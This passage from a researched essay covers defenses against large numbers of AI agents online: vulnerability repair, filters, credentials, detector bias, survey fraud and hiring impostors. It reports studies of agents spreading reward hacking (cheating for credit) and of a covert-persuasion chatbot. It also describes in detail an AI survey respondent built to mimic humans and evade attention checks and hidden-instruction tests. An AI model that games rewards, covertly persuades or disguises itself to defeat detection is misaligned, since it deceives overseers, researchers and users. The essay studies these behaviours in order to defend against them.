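Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, offers some evidence about *f*. It gives partner organizations access to the company's Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. As of November 2, it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
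|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

By this count, maintainers have fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported. A separate ledger of individual findings marks 217 as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, so only about 4% are fixed. At either rate, the model gives defenders no late advantage.

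The real situation is probably better. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some describe things that don't need a security repair. Poireault reports that by early November, curl's maintainers had confirmed six of 34 such reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. Many reports are also recent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public numbers leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. But Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches it counts.

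VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number of fixes in the ledger rose by 15. VulnCheck calls the overall result a "staggering failure". KIberblick accepts part of the criticism but thinks part of it rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates seems unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them. But the gap is a fair sign that AI finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them, and Anthropic itself says human review limits the pace.

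Dontje is more optimistic about the long run. Microsoft issued 1,415 vulnerability advisories in October, up from an average of about 100 a month before June. Much of the increase across the industry comes from a limited stock of old code. Once developers have cleared the backlog and routinely use AI to check new code, Dontje expects the numbers to level off and fall. This would be the late advantage for defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

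Whether it arrives depends on who does the repairs. A project with 1,000 old flaws that introduces 20 new ones a month would clear its backlog in just over a year if it repaired 100 a month. If its volunteers could manage only 15, the backlog would grow however good the search tools were. Dontje reports that large vendors are coping for now, while open-source projects are being flooded. Large vendors also build on open-source code, so flaws in the weaker projects can end up in the vendors' own products.

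### When two people find the same flaw

In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders do little to stop attackers by looking for flaws, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same ones. If a piece of software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten at random, fixing the defenders' ten removes only about 1% of the attackers' finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion at low levels of effort.

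Rediscovery now seems to be more common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. According to VulnCheck, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in under two months. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, although some duplicates could be flaws that Claude found twice.

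Overlap makes each repair more valuable, because the repaired flaw is more likely to be one an attacker would have used. It also makes delay more dangerous. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a reported flaw, they have a 14% chance of finding it within three months. At 30% a month, the three-month chance is 66%.

For this reason, Anthropic is shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. From January 1, 2027, it will cut the usual 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. It acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers and plans to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible. A shorter deadline will help if it speeds up repairs, but if volunteers are already working as fast as they can, attackers may learn of more flaws before they are repaired.

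### Defenses that must work every time

A spam filter doesn't have the same prospect of a late advantage, because it must judge each message separately. It is more like Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defense. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Of 10 missiles, two get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through.

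In general, if *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, spread evenly, and each interceptor works with probability *P*, the number that get through is

*A* · (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

As long as *D*/*A* stays the same, the damage grows in proportion to the attack. Defenders would gain a late advantage only if they could surround the ship with a wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, since drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn.

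A forum's filter can face the same problem. Suppose a forum has 95,000 human posts and its filter catches 92% of machine posts. If machines submit 5,000 posts, 400 get through, and readers will rarely see one. If they submit 500,000, the same filter lets through 40,000, or about 30% of what readers see. The filter would have to catch 99.92% to keep the number at 400.

Filters may do better than this suggests, because a large campaign leaves more evidence. Thirty accounts that praise the same mattress are easier to connect than two. But an operator can use extra agents to make the accounts less alike, and a small forum has fewer records to compare.

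A credential with a low quota has an advantage as agents multiply. If only the 20,000 residents of a town can join a consultation, and each can join only once, a million agents can't add a 20,001st participant. The attacker still has to rent identities from residents, and extra agents make that cheaper only if they can recruit willing residents.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Software has a finite number of flaws, and a repair can protect everyone who installs it. It is less clear that people's vulnerabilities to persuasion are also finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe defer phishing and other attacks that manipulate people to later research.

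Human skill doesn't set the limit on how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) first found that AI was more persuasive than laypeople and elite competitive debaters. It then tested AI against 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a final study, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

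The conversations were in writing, which may have disadvantaged people used to speaking with donors. But agents also use text in forums, emails and chats, so the result applies directly to many of the spaces defenders want to protect.

Covert persuasion may be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot on 3,160 people. It secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

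The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so its users may have heard far less of the argument. The comparison therefore doesn't show that secrecy itself made the difference, but it does suggest that an assistant with a hidden political agenda would have trouble changing minds through occasional remarks. The 21-point effect is more worrying for defenders because it suggests that people can be strongly influenced even when the attempt to persuade them is open.

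Both experiments measure persuasion without testing any protection from it, so they leave open whether Buterin is right that a personal AI could defend someone against a slightly more capable persuader. A direct test would give some participants an assistant that checks the persuader's claims, then measure whether their opinions move less than those of participants without one.

Persuasion has some natural limits. People have only so many hours for reading, opinions can move only so far, and rival campaigns may cancel each other out. But those limits don't necessarily favor the defender. A campaign that has already filled someone's attention has achieved most of its aim. An attacker can also keep inventing arguments, so a defender can't refute them all in advance.

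Fraud may be easier to defend against than political persuasion. Many scams end in the same few requests, which an assistant can recognize however the story begins, but a misleading argument about taxes has no equivalent warning sign.

A more capable assistant might not solve the problem either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a field approaches a performance ceiling, better models give defenders little advantage. The outcome then depends on whether the ability itself favors attack or defense. If persuasive AI reached such a ceiling, Maria's assistant could protect her only if exposing a misleading argument were easier than making one.

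### Working within the law

Attackers can ignore rules that defenders have to follow, as Christiano's discussion of scruples suggests. For software flaws, the main difficulty is that defenders need other people's consent. Anthropic can find a flaw in an open-source program, but it can't install a patch on strangers' servers. If a hospital needs two weeks to test the patch and an attacker can work out the flaw from it in a day, the attacker has 13 days to exploit the flaw.

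Lawful defenders can also cooperate in ways that criminals can't. According to Dontje, Microsoft gives Talos extra information about the vulnerabilities that attackers are most likely to exploit. Talos can then have protection ready when Microsoft announces them, which helps customers who haven't patched yet.

The law restricts defenders less on their own property. Reddit doesn't need a spammer's permission to close an account, and a forum can limit how often newcomers post. A defender is in a much weaker position if it depends on thousands of independent organizations to act.

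### A lead of six or seven months

Defenders may have better AI than many attackers do. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Downloadable models appeal to attackers because no company can monitor their use or cut off access.

A six-month lead should be enough to repair many flaws, since exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's findings reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. But the lead is useful only if repairs keep up. Anthropic's models had been finding flaws for Glasswing since April, and by November maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, downloadable models may now be able to find some of the unrepaired flaws that Anthropic's models found early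 on.

The lead also doesn't protect against every attacker. Some will get around the safeguards on closed models, and a government may have strong models of its own. Studying a patch may require less ability than finding a new flaw, in which case an older model could be good enough.

In some fields, even having a much more capable AI than the attacker may not help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency* gives the example of an AI that is very good at predicting protein structures but still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Defense is easier in software, because a developer who understands a flaw can usually fix it.

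### Defensive agents that fail together

A platform that faces millions of agents will probably need many agents of its own, and it can't assume they will make independent mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing the work, spreads among agents. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

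Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents weren't defending a website, so the numbers can't be applied directly to moderation. But a defensive agent could cheat in a similar way, for example by marking reports as "reviewed" without reading them. If other agents can see that this earns credit, they may start doing it too.

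Shared mistakes would undermine the usual reason for having several reviewers. Suppose each of three agents misses 10% of harmful posts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful post in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, they will all miss one in 10, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Using different models may help, though Vaid's results suggest that agents can also pick up bad habits from watching each other.

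Attackers' agents can also fail to do their work. An operator who pays for 10,000 agents to spread a rumor may find that some reported posting it but never did. This harms attackers less than defenders, because a spam campaign can succeed with half its agents idle, while a moderation system that skips half its reports has failed at its main job.

A platform could keep its agents from seeing one another's work so that bad habits spread less easily. But the agents would then be less able to compare suspicious accounts, which is how a platform recognizes a coordinated campaign.

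## What each strategy costs the people it protects

A defense that stops hostile agents can still fail its users if it excludes people who belong in the space or requires too much of them to get in. Credentials, community rules and defensive AI all do this to some extent, but they burden different people.

### People who can't or won't get a credential

To comment on the bus lane under Porcelli's scheme, a resident needs state identification data, a wallet app and a device that can run it. A pensioner without a smartphone could not take part, nor could a migrant without legal status, though both may ride the bus every day. An iris scan requires no papers, but the person has to live within reach of an Orb and have eyes it can read.

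EU law makes the wallet voluntary and bars services from disadvantaging people who don't have one, so the city would have to offer another way in. An open web form would also admit agents. A paper form at the library would keep most agents out, but it would require a trip from people who may find travel hard.

Accepting more kinds of issuer would help some of those left out. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists banks, health insurers and mobile operators among the organizations that already know a person and could vouch for them. But these organizations usually identified the person from an official document, so someone who has never had one gains little.

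Many people who could pass an identity check decide not to. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, recruited 1,635 adults for what looked like a study of R-rated film clips. Before seeing any clips, participants had to prove their age to a company called AgeGuardian. The researchers had invented the company, and no photo or document ever left a participant's device. They assigned each person a type of check at random and recorded who finished:

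| Check | Completed |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face photo | 51% |
| Photo of a government ID | 23% |
| The same, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| The same, with a further promise to delete it | 27% |

When the ID check also tested whether a live person was present, completion fell to 18%. The subject matter and the unknown company probably made people warier than a city consultation would, and they lost nothing by leaving. A state wallet that people already use for banking might have a much higher completion rate. Still, the promises made no statistically significant difference, which should worry designers of anonymous credentials, because most people can't check a zero-knowledge proof any more than they can check a promise.

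### What identity checks collect

Age checks on adult websites, which 25 US states have passed laws requiring, provide data on what can happen when identity checks spread. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) reports on visits to the home pages of a million popular websites through connections in Texas and Georgia, which had such laws, and New York, which did not. Of the 780,391 sites that loaded from all three states, the researchers found services from outside age-check companies on 1,602 in Texas, 1,650 in Georgia and 619 in New York. These are minimum figures because the researchers couldn't see checks that appear only after a login.

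One British company, Yoti, appeared on more than 60% of the Texas and Georgia sites with checks, but most of those sites seem to belong to two operators. In Georgia, Minocha and colleagues link 701 of Yoti's 991 sites to Hammy Media and 214 to Multi Media, LLC. Yoti's share therefore reflects a couple of large contracts more than the separate choices of many site owners. The effect on visitors is much the same, because one company still handles a large share of the checks.

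The researchers also analyzed the code that Yoti runs in a visitor's browser. Depending on the method, Yoti collects a face photo, pictures of an ID or credit card details. The face check also gathers technical details such as the device's memory, processor type and operating system version, which could probably single out one device when combined with the network address. Yoti's page contacted outside services to look up the visitor's network address and location, so those services could tell that someone at that address was taking an age check. In card checks, the payment company Stripe received the name of the site the visitor wanted to enter. *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech researchers' summary, reports that Yoti has since indicated it fixed the Stripe problem, but the researchers haven't confirmed the fix.

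Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper* reports that Yoti calls the study's allegations of sharing facial images and other personal data "wholly false". The company has asked for a retraction and offered an independent expert full access to its technology. Yoti India, which may review IDs by hand, is the only recipient of face photos on the study's list, which is drawn from Yoti's privacy policies. But the same policies list outside organizations that receive names, document numbers and card details, so that part of the finding is based on Yoti's own statements.

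A support group that checked its members this way would ask them to trust a chain of companies they had never heard of. Blind tokens remove most of the problem, because the site never receives a document and the issuer never learns which site a person visits. KGI (2025), a policy institute at Georgetown University, recommended that New York require zero-knowledge proofs for social media age checks.

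Blind tokens leave some traces. If the state runs the issuer or obtains its records, it can identify the person each time someone presents identification data, so it knows who holds tokens and how often they collect more, but not where they use them. An internet provider can also see which addresses contact the issuer and which sites they visit. In Porcelli's ideal version, zero-knowledge proofs hide enrollment from the state, and the anonymity network Tor hides the visitor's address.

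### The power to cut someone off

An issuer needs a way to cancel credentials, for example when a phone is stolen, but a government could use the same power against a critic. Minocha and colleagues warn that the current standard for digital driver's licenses doesn't explain how to handle revocation, and that a badly designed system could let officials cut people off from the internet by invalidating their IDs.

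Porcelli's design only delays the effect. If the issuer's key lasts a month and the state revokes Maria's identification data on the 10th, her stored tokens keep working until the end of the month. After that, she can't enter any site that accepts only these tokens. Even the ideal version has this weakness, because Maria must still prove that the state hasn't revoked her data. Cryptography can hide which sites she visits, but it can't determine who may cancel her credential or on what grounds.

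The harm of losing a personhood credential depends on how many sites require one. Today, losing one would barely affect most people's lives. If newspapers, forums and job portals all required one, losing it would be closer to losing a passport.

People can also lose access when an issuer leaves the market. Yoti planned to stop offering its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10, 2026, after the data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users could keep the app but would receive no more updates. A court appeal could bring the app back to the app store.

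Adler and colleagues prefer having several issuers, which partly addresses both problems. If a site accepts credentials from several issuers, Maria can lose one credential and still get in, but the site has to tolerate more duplicate identities.

### Regulators' objections to World

World has run into data protection authorities in Europe, Asia and Africa. The main actions against it are:

| Place | Action | Main grounds | Last reported status |
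|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Bavaria) | Reprimand and erasure order, December 2024 | Iris codes stored as plain text; weak rights to erasure | World has appealed and may operate meanwhile, but paused in Germany |
| Spain | Suspension, March 2024; warning, February 2026 | Children's data, poor information, no way to withdraw consent; later, gaps in the risk assessment | Relaunch postponed, February 2026 |
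| Portugal | Temporary suspension, March 2024 | Children's data, poor information, no way to withdraw consent | World has resumed operations |
| Hong Kong | Finding of a violation, May 2024 | Unnecessary and excessive collection of face and iris images | Under orders to stop scanning, May 2024 |
| Kenya | Suspension, August 2023; court ruling, May 2025 | Consent obtained with digital tokens; no impact assessment | Under orders to stop and delete data, May 2025 |
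| Indonesia | Temporary suspension, May 2025 | Complaints of suspicious activity; possible breaches of rules for electronic systems | Suspension pending an inquiry, May 2025 |
| Philippines | Cease-and-desist order, October 2025 | Paid consent, poor information, excessive data | World said it would appeal |
| Thailand | Order to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's data, November 2025 | Possible illegal transfers abroad | Under orders to stop, November 2025 |

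Authorities in France, the United Kingdom and South Korea have also opened investigations.

Many of the objections concern how World signed people up, which it could change without redesigning the credential. It gave many newcomers its own cryptocurrency. CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection* reports that the Kenyan court barred it from using digital tokens to lure people into consenting. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision* says the complaints that led to Spain's suspension included the collection of children's biometrics. In the Philippines, World replied that people misunderstand the project, because World ID stores no name, address or age, only proof that the user is human (Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data*). That reply addresses worries about identity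 documents but not the complaint that World paid for consent.

Spain's data regulator went further in a 2026 warning to World, which had planned to return with a site in Barcelona, offering services and subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026), the company argued that it wasn't processing the specially protected kind of biometric data because it checks that people are unique without identifying them. The regulator provisionally disagreed. It also wanted World to consider whether a method without biometrics would work equally well, a harder question now that European states are building identity wallets. The warning didn't find a violation or forbid the relaunch, but three days later the regulator said the relaunch had been postponed over data protection concerns, according to MLex's *'Tools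 for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

Bavaria's regulator is World's lead regulator in the EU because the company has its European headquarters there. The regulator reprimanded World for keeping plain-text iris codes in a database from July 2023 to May 2024, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. The order, BayLDA (2025), requires World to erase codes collected up to December 13, 2024 that it still keeps to compare with those of new users. World must do this within one week of the decision becoming final.

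World's chief privacy officer says the German regulator's decision concerns methods the company has dropped (Biometric Update, *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*). World now splits each iris code into three pieces and says it no longer holds the originals. It has appealed, asking whether this meets the EU's legal definition of anonymization (Euronews, 2024).

The right to erasure is hard to reconcile with a limit of one credential per person. If World deletes every trace of Maria's iris, it can't recognize her when she enrolls again. World could cancel her old credential at the same time so that she never holds two, but her new one would produce new nullifiers, and a forum that had banned her couldn't tell she was the same person. A state register largely avoids this conflict because the state already keeps records of its residents for other purposes.

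### False accusations

A community rule costs a member almost nothing until someone accuses them of breaking it. Some people face that risk more than others.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are. People with smaller English vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words, as language models do. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only about 12% of the AI-edited versions on average.

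Later work suggests that careful training can avoid this bias. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors from essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. But detecting AI text in one exam is easier than detecting it across a whole forum. The best commercial detectors now flag very few human texts overall, but a low average can hide a high rate for a small group. If 2% of a forum's members write in a style that a detector wrongly flags 20% of the time, and it never flags anyone else, its overall false positive rate is 0.4%.

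Editing with AI now creates a different risk, that a detector will flag the writer's own work. In one test, Pangram flagged well over half of the human-written abstracts after light AI editing. People writing in a second language and many people with dyslexia have more reason than most to ask for such editing. Wikipedia allows AI suggestions for improving one's own text, so an editor can follow the rules and still appear to have broken them. Hacker News forbids AI editing, and its moderator responds that readers will forgive imperfect English.

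That reply is less helpful to someone whose disability makes writing slow or painful. A person who types a few key words with an eye tracker and has a model turn them into sentences may have no practical way to write the post themselves. A forum could exempt assistive use, but its moderators would then have to ask about members' health or accept every claim, including false ones from spammers. They could also ask whether the author can answer questions about the post, as curl did with security reports. That takes more of the moderators' time but doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability.

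Disabled people may also browse with AI help. A blind resident could have an agent read the city's consultation page aloud and fill in the form from her spoken answers. A behavioral check may flag her submission as a bot's because the form was filled in instantly, without mouse movements. Visual puzzles have long excluded blind users. A credential that permits delegation would let her agent in without requiring her to explain why she uses one, whereas a site that bans all agents would turn her away.

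### What defensive AI needs to see

Defensive AI monitors Maria's behavior instead of asking her for identification. To notice thirty accounts praising the same mattress, Reddit's systems have to examine many ordinary accounts as well. Background scoring such as reCAPTCHA v3 can monitor her even if she only wants to read a page. This monitoring may continue through every visit, whereas identity checks are occasional.

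The Stripe leak shows that the two kinds of surveillance can combine. Minocha and colleagues found that when Yoti used Stripe to check a card, Stripe's fraud-detection system collected the name of the adult site the customer came from. That name may help catch fraud, but it also reveals something the customer would probably rather keep private.

People who protect their privacy give these systems less information to judge them by. Many sites block VPN users, and Porcelli notes that sites challenge Tor users most often. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, reCAPTCHA v3 relied heavily on session history, so a real person with a new laptop or an empty browsing history may score worse than a bot with a borrowed session. Anonymous tokens can help. Privacy Pass, the system that carries Porcelli's tokens, was designed for Tor users who kept facing puzzles.

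Defensive AI that runs on the user's own device, such as the Pixel's scam detection, needs to share much less data. But it also has access to much less data than a platform does, so more privacy can mean weaker protection against coordinated fraud.

Good protection is also unevenly spread. Reddit can pay for its own filters, and large software companies can get early help from Anthropic's strongest models, but a small forum depends on what suppliers give away, such as Cloudflare's maze for bots. Many sites rely on the same supplier, so if Google's reCAPTCHA v3 misjudges Maria's browser, she may have trouble on thousands of them. Software repairs are fairer, since a free patch to an open-source program protects everyone who installs it.

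### Who pays for a mistake

The person on the wrong end of an error rarely chose the system that made it, and the chance of getting it put right varies a good deal:

| Defense | Mistake | Who bears the cost | Where they can turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | An issuer refuses or revokes a real person's credential | That person, on every site that relies on the issuer | The issuer, a regulator or a court |
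| Community rule | A moderator removes a post that a person wrote | The author, usually on one site | Other moderators |
| Defensive AI | A filter blocks a genuine user | That user, sometimes on many sites | The platform, if it gives notice |
| Defensive AI | A filter misses a scam | The victim | A bank or the police, after the loss |

A public authority that wrongly revokes an ID should at least have a formal procedure for complaints, but correcting the error may take months. The sites can't help, because a blind token prevents them from looking into an individual case. Moderators are easier to reach, but the accused person may have no evidence to offer, as happened to the longtime Wikipedia editor accused of using AI.

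The EU's Digital Services Act gives some help to people whom defensive AI wrongly flags. It requires all but the smallest platforms to let users contest a removal or suspension, and bars them from deciding complaints by software alone. These rules are less useful to someone with a poor background score, because she may see only another puzzle or a page that won't load, with no decision to contest and no sign that a machine has mistaken her for a bot.

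Using credentials and detectors together can make a wrongful ban harder to escape. Suppose a detector leads a forum to wrongly ban 1% of its 20,000 members. On an open forum, most of those 200 people could register again the same day. If each member had a single permanent nullifier, all 200 would stay out until somebody reversed the ban. If the forum instead used nullifiers that change every month, wrongful bans would expire on their own, but so would the bans on spammers.

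## Do the strategies carry over beyond the web?

A forum can close a suspicious account or ask for a credential. An employer interviewing a stranger by video and an engineer running a water plant have different options, though the same AI agents may reach all three.

A defense generalizes if it keeps working as circumstances change. Agents may become more numerous, more capable or more useful to the people who run them, and people may encounter them in a different setting. A ban is harder to enforce when agents are capable enough to pass as human. Usefulness is a separate concern because it changes what people want. If an agent saves Maria an hour a day, she has a reason to oppose the ban.

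A credential with a low quota still works well when there are more agents, and when they become more capable in most ways. It is weakest when agents become more useful, because people will lend them credentials more often and a site will lose more customers by turning them away. Community rules do worse, because capable agents are harder to catch and useful ones give people more to gain from breaking the rules.

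For counter-AI, a growing number of agents is a bigger problem for filters than for software repairs. Counter-AI can manage more capable agents only if the defenders' AI improves too. It works better when agents are useful, because a filter that looks for harm can let Maria's shopping agent through. But once many honest customers use agents, the filter can no longer treat machine-like behavior as a sign of abuse.

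How well either strategy suits a new setting depends on practical details, such as whether people can meet, how much the defender can observe and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### Online surveys

Researchers and pollsters often pay strangers to answer questions online. Someone can use AI agents to respond, either to collect the payments or to push the results toward a chosen answer.

Sean Westwood, who studies government at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent to test this. He describes it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in PNAS. One layer of software reads the survey page, transcribes any video and describes any images. A language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, then answers as an invented person with a set age, income, education and home state, taking account of its earlier answers. The software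 waits for a plausible reading time, then enters the answer with humanlike mouse movements and typing, including corrected typos. Westwood used one general prompt of about 500 words for every experiment.

The respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which catch people who aren't reading the questions. One question included instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi. The respondent always typed 17. It also adjusted its apparent knowledge to its persona, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. Westwood concedes that its overall score of about 75% was unrealistically high for a typical person.

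In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a survey platform. Companies such as Prolific keep a history of each respondent, check their devices and look for odd patterns across surveys. An agent would have to build a credible account and avoid suspicion for months. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and PNAS rejected the reply. The distinction is still a good one, and later evidence supports it for some platforms.

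That evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several kinds of agent, and kept the five tests that caught many agents but few people. The tests looked at typing patterns, asked for knowledge that few people have, hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and used reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each:

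| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk panel | 41.0% |

Failing a test doesn't prove that an agent answered, because a person who looks up or pastes an answer can fail too. But the platform matters. Prolific, which advertises its participants as ID-checked, did not differ significantly from the in-person group. Zhang and colleagues also found that the platforms with low failure rates enroll people in ways that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents.

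Screening can make some of the data from a weaker platform usable. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test. Screening also wastes responses, so at these failure rates a researcher who wants 1,000 usable answers needs about 1,064 respondents from Prolific and 1,695 from MTurk.

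Screening also relies on secrecy. Six experts built agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught those agents every time. A seventh expert knew all the tests and built an agent that passed the four it tried to evade. That agent took 22.5 minutes to finish the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run to earn $1. Nobody would run it for the payment, but someone who wanted to distort a poll might, since 500 fake answers would cost them about $2,600 after payments.

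Cheaper agents exist, though they are easier to catch. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by running each through a survey 40 times. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. One hidden instruction caught the three free agents every time but none of the four fully commercial ones. Logging pasted text caught two of the commercial agents every time and none of the free ones. Each of the nine agents failed at least one test, so no agent in these two studies was both cheap and able to pass a full set of tests.

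It is less clear how much the written answers help. Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or self-ratings did. But Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) report in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that agents with complete personas pushed the performance of text detectors toward chance. The results may differ because Rilla and colleagues compared each agent's average answer with the human average, which is easier than judging one respondent. Wang and colleagues raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best existing detector by combining several behavioral cues.

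Verifying people doesn't show who wrote their answers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but an ID check can't show which. People can also trade accounts, much as they could rent out personhood credentials. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale.

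Interviewing people face to face avoids most of these problems. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that two long-running academic surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, interview this way and have virtually no trouble with AI respondents. These surveys also choose whom to approach, so an agent can't volunteer. Westwood recommends investing in such methods again, but interviewers cost far more than an online panel, and many small studies couldn't afford them.

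### Remote hiring and video calls

*Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026), published by the news site The Markup, reports that the site's advertisement for one remote job attracted AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam. An employer can ignore a bad application, but an impostor who gets hired may gain access to the company's systems.

The best-documented impostors are people. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how North Korean workers posed as US residents to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people and brought in more than $5 million. Accomplices ran "laptop farms" in the United States. In two related cases, the Justice Department says employers shipped laptops to the accomplices'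 homes, believing the workers they had hired lived there. A Ukrainian man received five years in prison for his part in a scheme that sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*).

The fraud works without AI, but AI could make it easier by writing applications, changing a face on video or letting one worker hold more jobs. Video fakes have already fooled an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of real colleagues.

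An employer could run a deepfake detector during interviews. Suppose it interviews 2,000 candidates, of whom 10 use a false face, and the detector catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine candidates. The detector will flag nine impostors and about 20 honest people, so the employer needs another way to check everyone flagged. The detector will also miss a worker who shows his own face but gives a stolen name. The mathematical limit on text detectors applies to video too.

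Meeting in person ties a face to a document and a place. The people running a laptop farm would have had to send someone who resembled the person on the stolen ID. An employer could get part of the same protection by requiring new staff to collect their laptops from an office. The expense is manageable because the employer has to meet only the finalists for each job, even if agents send 5,000 applications for it.

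A meeting doesn't show who will do the work. A genuine applicant can get the job and then hand it to an agent or a stranger, just as Maria can delegate her credential. Traveling to the meeting is also a burden for people who live far away or have a disability, and some of them want remote work for that reason. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026) calls new identity checks a "depressing consequence of the AI arms race in recruitment".

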